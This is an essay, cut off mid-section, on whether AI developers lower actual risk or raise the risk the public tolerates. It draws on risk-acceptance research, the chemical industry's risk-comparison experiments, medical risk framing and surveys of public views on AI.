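# Whether AI developers reduce risk or raise the risk the public accepts

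## Actual, perceived and tolerated risk

Acceptable risk is the amount of harm a society will put up with from a technology in return for its benefits. Cars, medicines, power stations and chemical plants all kill or injure some people, and nobody can make them risk-free, so somebody has to decide how much harm is too much. A company whose product exceeds that limit can make the product less dangerous, or it can persuade the public or a regulator to accept more harm.

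The same choice now faces frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that whenever such a company releases a model, it accepts some level of risk to the public. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the job of deciding how much risk is tolerable, and have used talk of an arms race with China to loosen the limits. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military use, but their charge is a general one. It may be wrong, or true of only some companies. Testing it requires separating actual, perceived and tolerated risk, which everyday talk about safety treats as the same thing.

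### Three quantities and one machine

Actual risk is the probability and severity of the harm a technology causes, whatever anyone believes about it. Perceived risk is how large people believe the actual risk is. Risk tolerance, or the acceptable-risk threshold, is the most risk that people, or a regulator acting for them, will accept from a technology.

Suppose a machine kills 8 of every 100,000 people each year. Everyone knows the figure, but the public will tolerate only 2. The developer can make the machine acceptable by cutting the deaths to 2, persuading people that the figure is already 2, or persuading them that 8 is acceptable. The results for a country of 50 million people are as follows.

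| What the developer does | Actual risk (per 100,000) | Perceived risk | Tolerated risk | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Makes the machine safer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Persuades people that the figure is 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Persuades people that 8 is acceptable | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4,000 |

Only the safer machine saves the 3,000 lives, but the public stops objecting in all three cases, and sales figures or an approval poll might look identical. This makes it hard to judge a developer by how the public responds to it.

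A tolerance shift is a rise in tolerance that does not come from a fall in actual risk. The term is neutral, since people can have good reasons to accept more risk. Real cases can also combine a tolerance shift with a fall in actual risk. If a developer cuts deaths to 5 and campaigns for a limit of 5, for example, it has saved 1,500 lives a year and also moved the limit.

The developer also has some choice about which number to publish. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm, here 8 in 100,000. Relative risk is one risk divided by another. Compared with an older machine that kills 16 in 100,000, the new one is half as deadly. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to a baseline, the risk chosen for comparison. If people would otherwise use a rival machine that kills 7 in 100,000, the new one adds 1 in 100,000. All three figures can be true at once, but only the absolute one can be compared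 directly with a tolerance of 2. The other two depend on the choice of baseline, which matters for AI because some developers' policies rely on marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a possible marginal limit, under which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal cyber damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

### Reading tolerance from behaviour

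Finding out what risk the public tolerates is harder than stipulating a figure such as 2 in 100,000. In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring it from the risks people already run. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) sets out two assumptions behind this method. The first is that national accident records show consistent patterns in deaths from the public use of technology, and the second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be used for prediction.

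Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a range of activities and plotted one against the other, with separate curves for risks people choose and risks they cannot easily avoid. He tentatively concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Finally, people seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

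Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his neat relationships between risk and benefit did not hold. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, the power was roughly six once they dropped natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the benefit axis, leaving only three points. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could hold between them, and Otway and Cohen called any such number speculative. Starr's inputs were just as uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on its share of national energy use, but the utility industry's revenue gave a figure nearer $100. In his data on miners' pay, risk appeared to rise with the cube of the wage, but the relationship became roughly linear when Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would have earned for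 basic work without the danger.

Starr's method has a deeper fault that better data would not have fixed. Accident records count deaths but don't show what people believed about the risk when they took it. Suppose the public keeps using the machine that kills 8 because its developer has persuaded everyone that the figure is 2. An analyst using Starr's method would record a tolerance of 8, treating people who were deceived as if they had consented. People may also take a risk for reasons that have little to do with its size. While driving was becoming more common and safer in America, participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, but disposable income also rose about fourfold, so many of the new drivers may have started driving because they could afford a car for the first time.

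Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen's criticism was partly aimed at readers who ignored those caveats. Starr's idea that people treat chosen and imposed risks differently has held up much better than his estimate that they accept chosen risks about 1,000 times as great as imposed ones.

### Asking people what they would accept

The alternative is to ask people directly. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016) repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

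Some participants rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. The least risky item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. Then everyone said whether each item could be riskier, was acceptable as it stood, or was too risky, and by what factor it would have to change. Dividing perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable level. In 2013, motor vehicles scored 50 for perceived risk, and the participants who had rated risks wanted them 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but a factor close to 1, so the same people who thought them very dangerous also tolerated the danger, on average.

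The procedure also distinguishes a fall in perceived risk from a rise in tolerated risk, whereas a poll that asks only whether the machine is safe enough would get a "yes" in both cases. Suppose people believe that the machine kills 8 and they tolerate 2. They will say it must be four times safer, and 8 ÷ 4 gives a tolerance of 2. If the developer persuades them that it kills only 2, they will call it acceptable, and the calculated tolerance will still be 2 (2 ÷ 1). If the developer instead persuades them that killing 8 is acceptable, the calculated tolerance will rise to 8 (8 ÷ 1).

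In the 1978 survey, about half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, and 40% were that its risk was acceptable. In 2013 the shares were 26% and 66%. Fox-Glassman and Weber thought it perhaps more likely that many of the risks had fallen than that people had become more tolerant of them. The share of Americans who smoke dropped from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, and firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. Fox-Glassman and Weber also allowed that the Oregon group, which was liberal and environmentally minded, may have held stricter standards to begin with. The two samples are too small and dissimilar to settle which explanation is right, and the rise in acceptance does not prove that anyone persuaded the public to accept more risk.

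In 1978, participants accepted somewhat higher risks from items they saw as more beneficial, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlation had disappeared. This doesn't show that people ignore benefits, because comparing average scores across 30 very different items can easily miss a trade-off that individuals make case by case. But it does leave little survey evidence for Starr's link between benefit and tolerated risk. Later researchers have asked about self-driving cars more directly, by having people name a level of risk they would accept.

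### Why people accept one risk and refuse an equal one

Smoking and nuclear power had similar perceived-risk scores in 2013, at 56 and 64. Among participants who had rated risks, however, the acceptable level was 59 for smoking and about 25 for nuclear power. On seven-point scales, participants rated smoking as voluntary, fairly controllable and not much dreaded. They rated nuclear power as involuntary, almost impossible for an exposed person to control, and dreaded at a gut level. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that such qualities mostly reduce to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, and that by 2013 the dread dimension also included lack of choice and lack of control.

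Choice and control change what a person can do about a risk, so people have reason to consider them as well as the probability of death. Someone who chooses a risk has usually weighed it against something they want, and can stop when it is no longer worth it. Someone with control can lower their own risk by taking care. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, compares a middle-aged worker who lives beside a plant's gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Their exposure may be the same, but only the worker gets something in return, a difference that a standard based solely on the probability of death would miss. Dread is harder to justify this way, though it is associated with some real differences, such as whether an accident kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once.

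Industry has long known about these qualities. In 1988 the American chemical industry's trade association published *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual to help plant managers explain air emissions to their neighbours. It listed 18 factors that raise or lower public concern, among them trust in institutions, harm to children and a fair distribution of risks and benefits. It also warned managers that comparing an involuntary risk with a voluntary one was likely to backfire. Sandman has since called the manual's appendices, including the list of factors, outdated.

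Dread, choice and control explain much of how risky something feels, but less of how much risk people will accept from it. In the 2013 data, the two dimensions accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 items but only about 21% of the variation in acceptable risk. There were also exceptions, such as skiing, which participants rated as highly voluntary and not very dreadful but still wanted to be 7 to 12 times safer.

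All this casts doubt on the idea of a single tolerated level of risk. Fischhoff argues that people accept courses of action, with their risks and benefits together, and never a level of risk in isolation. A driver who takes a chance to overtake a slow car may wait until well after the bars close to drive home, to avoid drunk drivers. The tolerance of 2 in the worked example therefore depends on the machine's benefits, the alternatives to it, and how its harms fall on particular people. If any of those changes, the number may properly change too.

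### How engineers and regulators set the limit

Regulators have to act before the psychology of risk is settled, and some set numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They also cite the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A fixed limit is clear, but it gives a company a reason to produce low estimates and persuade the regulator that a machine that kills 8 people kills only 2.

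British workplace law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces it, traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must take the precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. The test deliberately favours safety, so an employer may have to take a precaution that costs more than it is worth in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, £1 million is plainly too much to spend to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. For most decisions between these extremes, inspectors look to recognised good practice.

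ALARP requires a developer to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes, not to reach a set number of deaths. If a cheap guard would cut the machine's deaths from 8 to 5, the developer must fit it. If another cheap guard would cut them to 1, the developer must fit that too, even though the public would have accepted 2. If every further safeguard cost far too much, the regulator might approve the machine at 8 deaths unless a separate limit applied. The developer's claims to the regulator about the cost of safeguards therefore matter nearly as much as its claims about deaths.

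The other common engineering rule is that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces or resembles. French law applies this rule to automated road transport under the name GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"). STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided transport, quotes the relevant article of the transport code in its *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). Under that article, the overall level of safety for users, staff and third parties must at least match the existing level, or the level that comparable systems achieve, given current engineering practice, experience with those systems and reasonably foreseeable traffic on the route. Where no comparable system exists, a developer may establish the level of safety through a dedicated study.

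The result of this kind of rule depends on the reference system. A machine that kills 8 passes if the reference is an old machine that kills 16, but fails if it is a modern one that kills 3. STRMTG therefore gives rules for choosing the reference, and French law provides for approved outside bodies to assess the safety of the system. The choice of reference for AI is disputed. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. But someone who has to choose between a human and a machine will want that comparison, so the objection seems stronger against using human performance as the only standard than against using it at all.

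### When changing tolerance is legitimate

Suppose the people who tolerate 2 deaths per 100,000 do not know that the machine also prevents 30 deaths per 100,000 among the same users. A developer who publishes sound evidence of this may well raise their tolerance without deceiving anyone. It matters that the benefit goes to the people who bear the risk. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is stricter than the usual cost-benefit test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. He concedes that nobody can interview everyone about everything, and that his principle needs compromises in practice. The principle is still a useful check on a developer who advertises large benefits to society in general.

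Correcting an error is also legitimate. If people believe that the machine kills 20, telling them that it kills 8 brings perceived risk closer to actual risk, and a regulator who based a strict limit on the wrong figure may reasonably revise the limit. HSE tells its inspectors to accept looser controls when evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less dangerous than they had thought, provided the remaining risk is still ALARP, and to press for stronger controls when evidence shows the opposite. One can apply the same standard to companies by checking whether they correct errors in their favour as readily as errors that hurt them.

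If a developer withholds a trial in which its machine killed 8 people and publishes one in which it killed 2, the public has not agreed to the actual machine, whatever it accepts afterwards. A flattering baseline is a subtler problem because every statement about it can be true. If a machine kills 8 people where the old model kills 16 and the best rival kills 3, it is both "half as deadly as the old model" and "nearly three times as deadly as the best rival". The right baseline is usually what people would do without the product, so the comparison with the old model is fair if they would keep using it but misleading if they would buy the rival. A workable test is whether people would keep their new tolerance after seeing the withheld evidence and the other plausible baselines.

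According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society judges whether to accept it. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds for AI, though they want companies to start experimenting with their own in the meantime. Fischhoff adds that people legitimately care about how such decisions are made as well as their outcomes. So it matters whether a developer argues openly for a higher limit before a regulator who can refuse, or sets the limit itself and announces that it has met it.

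Four questions follow for any case in which a company may have changed what the public accepts.

1. Did actual risk fall? The best evidence is a count of deaths, injuries or other harms that the company did not select.
2. Did perceived risk change? Only a measurement of what people believed before and after can answer this, and a belief that moved towards the truth counts differently from one that moved away.
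3. Did the tolerated level or the official limit change? Greater acceptance is not enough, because people also accept more when they think the risk has fallen.
4. Can that change be traced to the company? Timing alone is weak evidence, since incomes, familiarity and rival products change over the same years; experiments, internal documents and regulators' stated reasons are stronger.

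## Experiments on risk comparisons and framing

Experiments can show more clearly than sales figures or opinion polls whether a company's message changed what people believe or accept. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different version of the message. If the groups then answer differently, the message is the likely cause.

Much of this research concerns risk comparisons, statements that set one risk beside another. It began with advice that the American chemical industry paid for. Medical researchers have separately tested different ways of expressing the same change in risk. There are also now a few experiments on AI.

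### The chemical industry's ranking

In their 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Covello and colleagues sorted risk comparisons into 14 types and ranked the types in five tiers by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. For each type they drafted lines for an imaginary manager whose plant released ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, in a town of 3,500 people. The worst-case estimate was 0.007 extra cancers in the town, or 2 per million residents.

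| Tier | What the manager compares the plant's risk with |
|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time; an official standard; other estimates of the same risk |
| 2 | The risk with and without some action; the risk of alternative solutions; the same risk in other places |
| 3 | The peak risk at a particular time or place; the risk of the same harm from all sources |
| 4 | Cost; benefit; the risk to workers; other risks from the same plant; other specific causes of the same disease |
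| 5 (least acceptable) | Unrelated risks |

In a top-tier comparison, the manager tells residents that health risks from the plant's emissions have fallen by 40% in the year since it installed scrubbers. In a bottom-tier one, the manager says lightning is at least 140 times more likely to kill them than the emissions are to give them cancer.

The order reflects a worry about manipulation. The manual's chapter on comparisons, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, argues that people will learn from a comparison if they believe the company is letting them judge whether the risk is acceptable, but will resent it if the company seems to have decided already. The classic mistake was to tell people at a public meeting that the plant endangers them less than their drive there did. Listeners also hear that logic requires them to accept the smaller risk and that anyone who drives has lost the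 right to object. The chapter calls this a false argument. It says a comparison with the natural toxin in peanut butter could be even worse, because people at least recognise that driving is dangerous. A manager who tells mothers that the peanut butter they serve is riskier than the plant will probably sound patronising.

The tiers also differ in how much a company must do before it can use them. A manager can truthfully report a 40% fall in risk only if the risk has fallen, but can compare the plant's risk with that of lightning even if the company has neglected the equipment for years. If the public did prefer comparisons of the same risk over time, companies would have a reason to reduce the risk before they spoke. The trade association seems to have wanted comparisons that were easier to make. Sandman later recalled that the client was mainly interested in the appendices, which included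 ready-made comparison tables, and that he, Covello and Slovic wrote the rest of the manual to soften them. He also acknowledged that later research had not confirmed all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants" conclusions.

### The ranking fails its first test

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, gave the manual's 14 sample statements to four diverse groups of people. Participants imagined that a friend who managed the ethylene oxide plant wanted advice before speaking to residents of another town. They rated each statement on seven measures, including how clear and reassuring it was and whether it would build trust. Their ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and the comparison with unrelated risks did relatively well.

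Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had co-written the manual, replied the same year in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They accepted that critics might have been too hard on unrelated comparisons. But they pointed out that Roth and colleagues had used a single, calm scenario, and they expected such comparisons to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience. They also noted that in the manual's sample statement, the manager says the comparison is only meant to put the size of the risk in context. Real speakers often leave out this disclaimer and argue that a risk is acceptable because it is smaller than others people already accept.

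Slovic and colleagues ran a mock trial to show how fragile that argument is. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in a case where a company was accused of exposing a school's students and staff to unreasonable risk from asbestos insulation. All the jurors learned that three years at the school added an estimated 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks, such as 88,000 deaths per million from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 11 from eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day and 4 from living in a brick house. This group also read a statement from a defence expert who would have had no concern about sending family members to the school. A third group read all of this and then a rebuttal by an expert for the school.

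| What the jurors received | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The estimate, the comparisons and the defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of that and the rebuttal | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The rebuttal eliminated the entire effect, even though the school's expert conceded that the risk might be very low. The expert argued that average readings could miss peaks during repair work, and that accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting a smaller one. A safer material could also provide any benefit the children got from asbestos, and the children had no choice about attending the school.

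All the jurors knew the estimate of 0.23 per million, so the comparisons made the same figure seem smaller rather than correcting a mistaken one. The 30 jurors who had started with the estimate alone then saw the comparisons and answered again. Their average risk rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13, with 21 of them lowering it and nobody raising it, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. A yes-or-no verdict shows small changes in opinion less well than a seven-point scale, and some jurors may have wanted to appear consistent. Even so, the comparisons changed these jurors' view of the risk more easily than their view of whether the company had behaved reasonably.

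Slovic and colleagues urged caution about their results because the setting was artificial and the arguments were brief. The groups were also small, and the jurors who saw the comparisons alongside the defence expert's statement may have responded partly to the expert.

### Johnson's experiments in New Jersey

Most of the later evidence comes from Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency. In *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002), Johnson repeated the asbestos trial with the same materials and questions. The comparisons again lowered the ratings of risk and guilt, and the rebuttal again raised them, but both effects were much weaker than in 1990 and changed only a minority of judgments. People's demographic background and their general beliefs about risk, such as how likely cancer is after exposure to a carcinogen, mattered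 more.

Johnson also tried a version in which the defence expert raised the likely objections first and dismissed them. People who had read this "inoculation" shifted little or not at all after reading the rebuttal. Any company that speaks before its critics could benefit from this technique, which could work even when the company's answers are poor. The result also makes the original trial less reassuring, where one short rebuttal was enough to restore the jurors' concern.

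Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested the complaint that Roth and colleagues had used too friendly a setting. More than 200 New Jersey residents rated the 14 ethylene oxide statements. Some read the original scenario, and others read one in which the plant was in their own town, its safety was in dispute and the manager was a stranger. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking in either scenario. The ranking also did not fit the ratings of people who lived near industry or who said that the scenario made them angry. More than half of all ratings were positive, and preferences differed so much between individuals that Johnson doubted whether any single ranking could be right.

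More fundamentally, the manual predicted that people would resent a company that decided for them which risks were acceptable. Johnson (2004) tested this in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* by adding a sentence to some of the comparisons: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The 303 participants, again from New Jersey, did not rate comparisons with this sentence any lower than those without it. Participants who never saw the sentence were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk. They may have assumed that any factory manager who offered a comparison was trying to persuade them, whether or not the manager said so.

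Participants in this experiment judged the factory's risks and benefits as well as the quality of the comparisons. Reading the comparisons did not significantly reduce their estimates of the risk, but it raised their estimates of the benefit. Johnson had included the benefit question to test a theory that people judge risk and benefit partly from one general feeling about a technology, so that news of a low risk also makes the benefit look larger. If so, a safety message could make a product more acceptable without changing beliefs about its dangers. But people who read both the conflict scenario and the blunt sentence found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read the scenario without conflict.

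The form of the comparison also made little difference. *Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004) returned to the asbestos case with 309 residents and varied the format, the explanation and whether participants acted as jurors or parents. Concern about asbestos and beliefs about carcinogens together explained 33% of the variation in how hazardous people judged the situation. Adding demographics and every feature of the comparisons raised this only to 36%. After Johnson accounted for people's beliefs, the only feature that still mattered was the number of kinds of harm in the comparison. People who saw several, such as injuries or illnesses as well as deaths, reacted more negatively than those who saw one. A company that wants to reassure people therefore has some reason to publish a number for only one kind of harm.

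*Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) reports that risk comparisons had modest to weak effects on people's views of risk across the whole research programme. In one study, scenarios varied whether a chemical in a drinking-water source was just above or just below the official standard, and how far treatment then reduced it. Concern was high in every version. In another study, customers of two water utilities thought better of their tap water after seeing how it compared with other utilities' water, but were no less worried about its safety. Most participants were volunteers from parent-teacher associations, Scout groups and similar organisations, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the comparisons had much less effect than their advocates had hoped.

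Promises did better than comparisons. Johnson found that people responded particularly well when the company said it would keep looking for ways to reduce the risk, and suggested that a sincere promise of this kind might build more trust than any comparison. Such a promise can lead to a fall in actual risk, but it reassures people as soon as the company makes it. None of these experiments followed a real company long enough to find out whether it kept its promise.

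### How a risk is "halved"

The medical experiments vary how a single risk is expressed, without comparing it to other hazards. Suppose a drug cuts the chance of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The relative risk reduction is the fall divided by the starting risk, or 50%, so the manufacturer can truthfully say that the drug halves the risk. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 1 in 1,000, so a doctor would have to treat 1,000 people to prevent one heart attack. A drug that cut the risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000 would also halve it, but would prevent 100 heart attacks for every 1,000 people treated.

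| Way of expressing the benefit | From 2 to 1 in 1,000 | From 200 to 100 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 |
| People treated to prevent one heart attack | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of avoiding a heart attack | Rises from 99.8% to 99.9% | Rises from 80% to 90% |

Akl, Oxman and colleagues, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, pooled experiments on these formats for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They concluded that people may perceive a benefit as larger, and are more likely to be persuaded by it, when they see the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute reduction or the number of people who must be treated for one to benefit. They rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because none of the comparisons measured people's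 later behaviour. They were unsure whether the relative figure helps people make choices that fit their own values, and warned that it could mislead them.

The way a risk is presented can sway trained professionals too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old patient. Asked whether they would take a drug to reduce their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%, 68% of 132 doctors said yes. Only 18% of 136 said yes when asked about a drug that would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. But the second question also revealed the starting risk and spoke of survival instead of death, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from stating the benefit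 as a relative reduction.

In the randomised study *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, respondents were generally insensitive to the size of the reduction, whether or not they also saw the starting risk. If that holds outside medicine, a company that advertises a 30% cut in harm might get much the same response as one that advertises 60%, so companies would have less to gain from making the larger cut.

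Relative figures can also make a product look worse. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* reports a survey that varied what people learned about a drug before recommending for or against it. When they learned only that it doubled the risk of breast cancer, positive recommendations fell by more than two-thirds. The fall was smaller when they saw that the doubled risk was still very low in absolute terms. But the format did not appear to affect how people responded to the drug's benefit, a lower risk of heart disease. The researchers thought respondents may already have known roughly how common heart disease was. A company that wanted to use these effects would state its product's benefits in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms.

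One simple remedy is to print the absolute numbers. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed a "drug facts box", a short table of how often each good or bad outcome occurs with and without a drug, and tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009 as *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. Control groups read real drug advertisements with the usual dense summary of risks, and the other groups read the same advertisements with the box instead. In the trial on drugs that prevent heart disease, with 219 participants, 72% of those who saw the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, against 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. In the trial on heartburn drugs, with 231 participants, 68% of those who saw the box chose the more effective of two drugs, against 31% of the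 control group.

These trials suggest that relative figures can persuade readers by misleading them about the size of a benefit. A reader who accepts a drug because "halved" sounded impressive, then changes their mind on seeing "from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000", had not knowingly accepted its side effects for so small a benefit. The absolute numbers corrected their view of the benefit. Someone who sees the full table and still wants the drug has made a much better informed choice.

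### Experiments on AI

The closest AI research tests descriptions of the technology, not companies' safety claims. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied language that attributes human abilities to AI, such as writing that a model "thinks". Critics have argued that such language leads people to overestimate what AI can do. Between January and May 2026, American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles covered either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half the sets of articles used anthropomorphic language, and the rest made the same points without it.

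Hou and colleagues had 815 participants after excluding people who did poorly on reading tests. They measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. When they pooled the results for the two technologies, they found evidence that the wording had little or no effect on 12 of the outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. They also cite two earlier experiments that found no overall effect of such language on people's judgments of AI products. One of those experiments labelled the AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable".

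A null result is uninformative if participants' views could not have changed in one sitting, so Hou and colleagues gave another group, of whom 97 remained in the analysis, a "Doomsday" packet of published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views on the effect on society had changed than if they had not, and the ratio for safety testing was about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising given what they had just read.

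The finding on safety testing is weaker than the ratio suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from the questions. The result on society is more reliable because it comes from the same question asked before and after. It shows that alarming articles can quickly make people more negative about AI, but a company's reassuring articles might not make them more positive to the same degree.

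Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, came closer to testing a safety claim. In May 2024 they asked AI researchers and members of the American public to imagine that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. One group learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely for the model, another learned that it had none, and a control group learned nothing about safeguards. Everyone then said how strongly they supported or opposed the project.

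| Condition | Public who supported the project | AI researchers who supported the project |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 21% | 22% |
| No information about safeguards | 42% | 54% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 56% |

On a five-point scale, support was about one point higher with safeguards than without them. Almost all of the gap came from lower support among people who learned that there were no safeguards, whose average was 0.9 points below the control group's. The safeguards group did not differ significantly from the control group, so the gap does not show that announcing safeguards wins much support. Perhaps people assume that a serious company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so an announcement only confirms what they expected.

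The evidence is indirect because these safeguards protect the model from suffering, not people from the model. The scenario also presented the safeguards as fact, whereas the public has to decide whether to believe a real company's claims. If the pattern carried over to ordinary safety, though, a company would gain little from advertising its precautions and lose a lot if people discovered it had none. It would then have a motive to publish something that looked like safeguards, and real and hollow safeguards would serve that purpose equally well.

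Neither experiment used a safety message published by an AI developer. A direct test would give one group a developer's account of its safety tests, a second group the same account with an outside critique, and a third group neither. Participants would then estimate the chance of serious harm and state the highest chance they would accept.

### Perception, acceptance and repeated messages

These studies mostly don't show whether people accept more risk or only perceive less of it. The asbestos jurors' risk ratings measured perceived risk. Their verdicts came closer to measuring acceptance, since they had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. But the ratings and verdicts changed together in the main comparison, so the risk comparisons may have changed the verdicts simply by making the risk seem smaller. The medical trials have the same problem, because willingness to take a drug is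 a form of acceptance but may rise because the benefit looks larger. Roth and colleagues measured how acceptable people found the manager's statements, and a resident can find a statement clear and helpful while still wanting the plant to close. Hou and colleagues measured beliefs and attitudes about AI, and Dreksler and colleagues measured support for a project without asking how likely people thought suffering was.

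Johnson's experiment with 303 people came closest to separating perceived risk from acceptance, and it found no fall in perceived risk and no general rise in acceptance. None of these studies showed a tolerance shift in the strict sense, where people accept a higher level of risk while their beliefs about the risk and the benefit stay the same. They did show that wording can change how large a risk or benefit seems, sometimes by a lot in medicine but usually only a little for factories.

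A single session with a made-up case is also a poor model of how companies communicate. Johnson expected comparisons to have the most effect when people hear them often and from several sources they trust, and Hou and colleagues did not rule out that small effects build up over time. If a message changed the mind of one reader in 200, the effect would be almost impossible to detect among 815 participants, but it would amount to 500,000 people in an audience of 100 million. Over several years, however, people also hear from critics, read about accidents and use the product themselves, and any of these could cancel the company's message as thoroughly as the rebuttal did in the asbestos trial.

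Short experiments also fail to detect earlier influences on people's beliefs. In Johnson's study of formats, people's prior beliefs explained far more of their reactions than anything they read during the study. Those beliefs may have come from parents, doctors, newspapers or campaigners, and perhaps partly from decades of industry advertising. If a company had shaped people's beliefs before they joined the study, the experiment would have counted its influence as part of their existing opinions.

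## Surveys of the risk people say they accept

To find out whether the public tolerates more risk than it used to, researchers need to estimate the level it tolerates and repeat the estimate over several years. They have a method for doing this with self-driving cars and have used it in China and South Korea. Most polls about AI in general only ask how people feel about it or how likely they think some harm is.

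### From answers to a death rate

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China to judge eight road death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million. They listed specific rates because few people could name the highest one they would accept. For each rate, people could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers randomly assigned 239 people to consider ordinary cars and 260 to consider a future in which self-driving cars provided everyday transport.

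The acceptance rate is the share of people who chose one of the last two answers. It fell by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the death rate rose tenfold, so the researchers could fit a line to the logarithm of the death rate:

acceptance rate = a − b × log₁₀(death rate)

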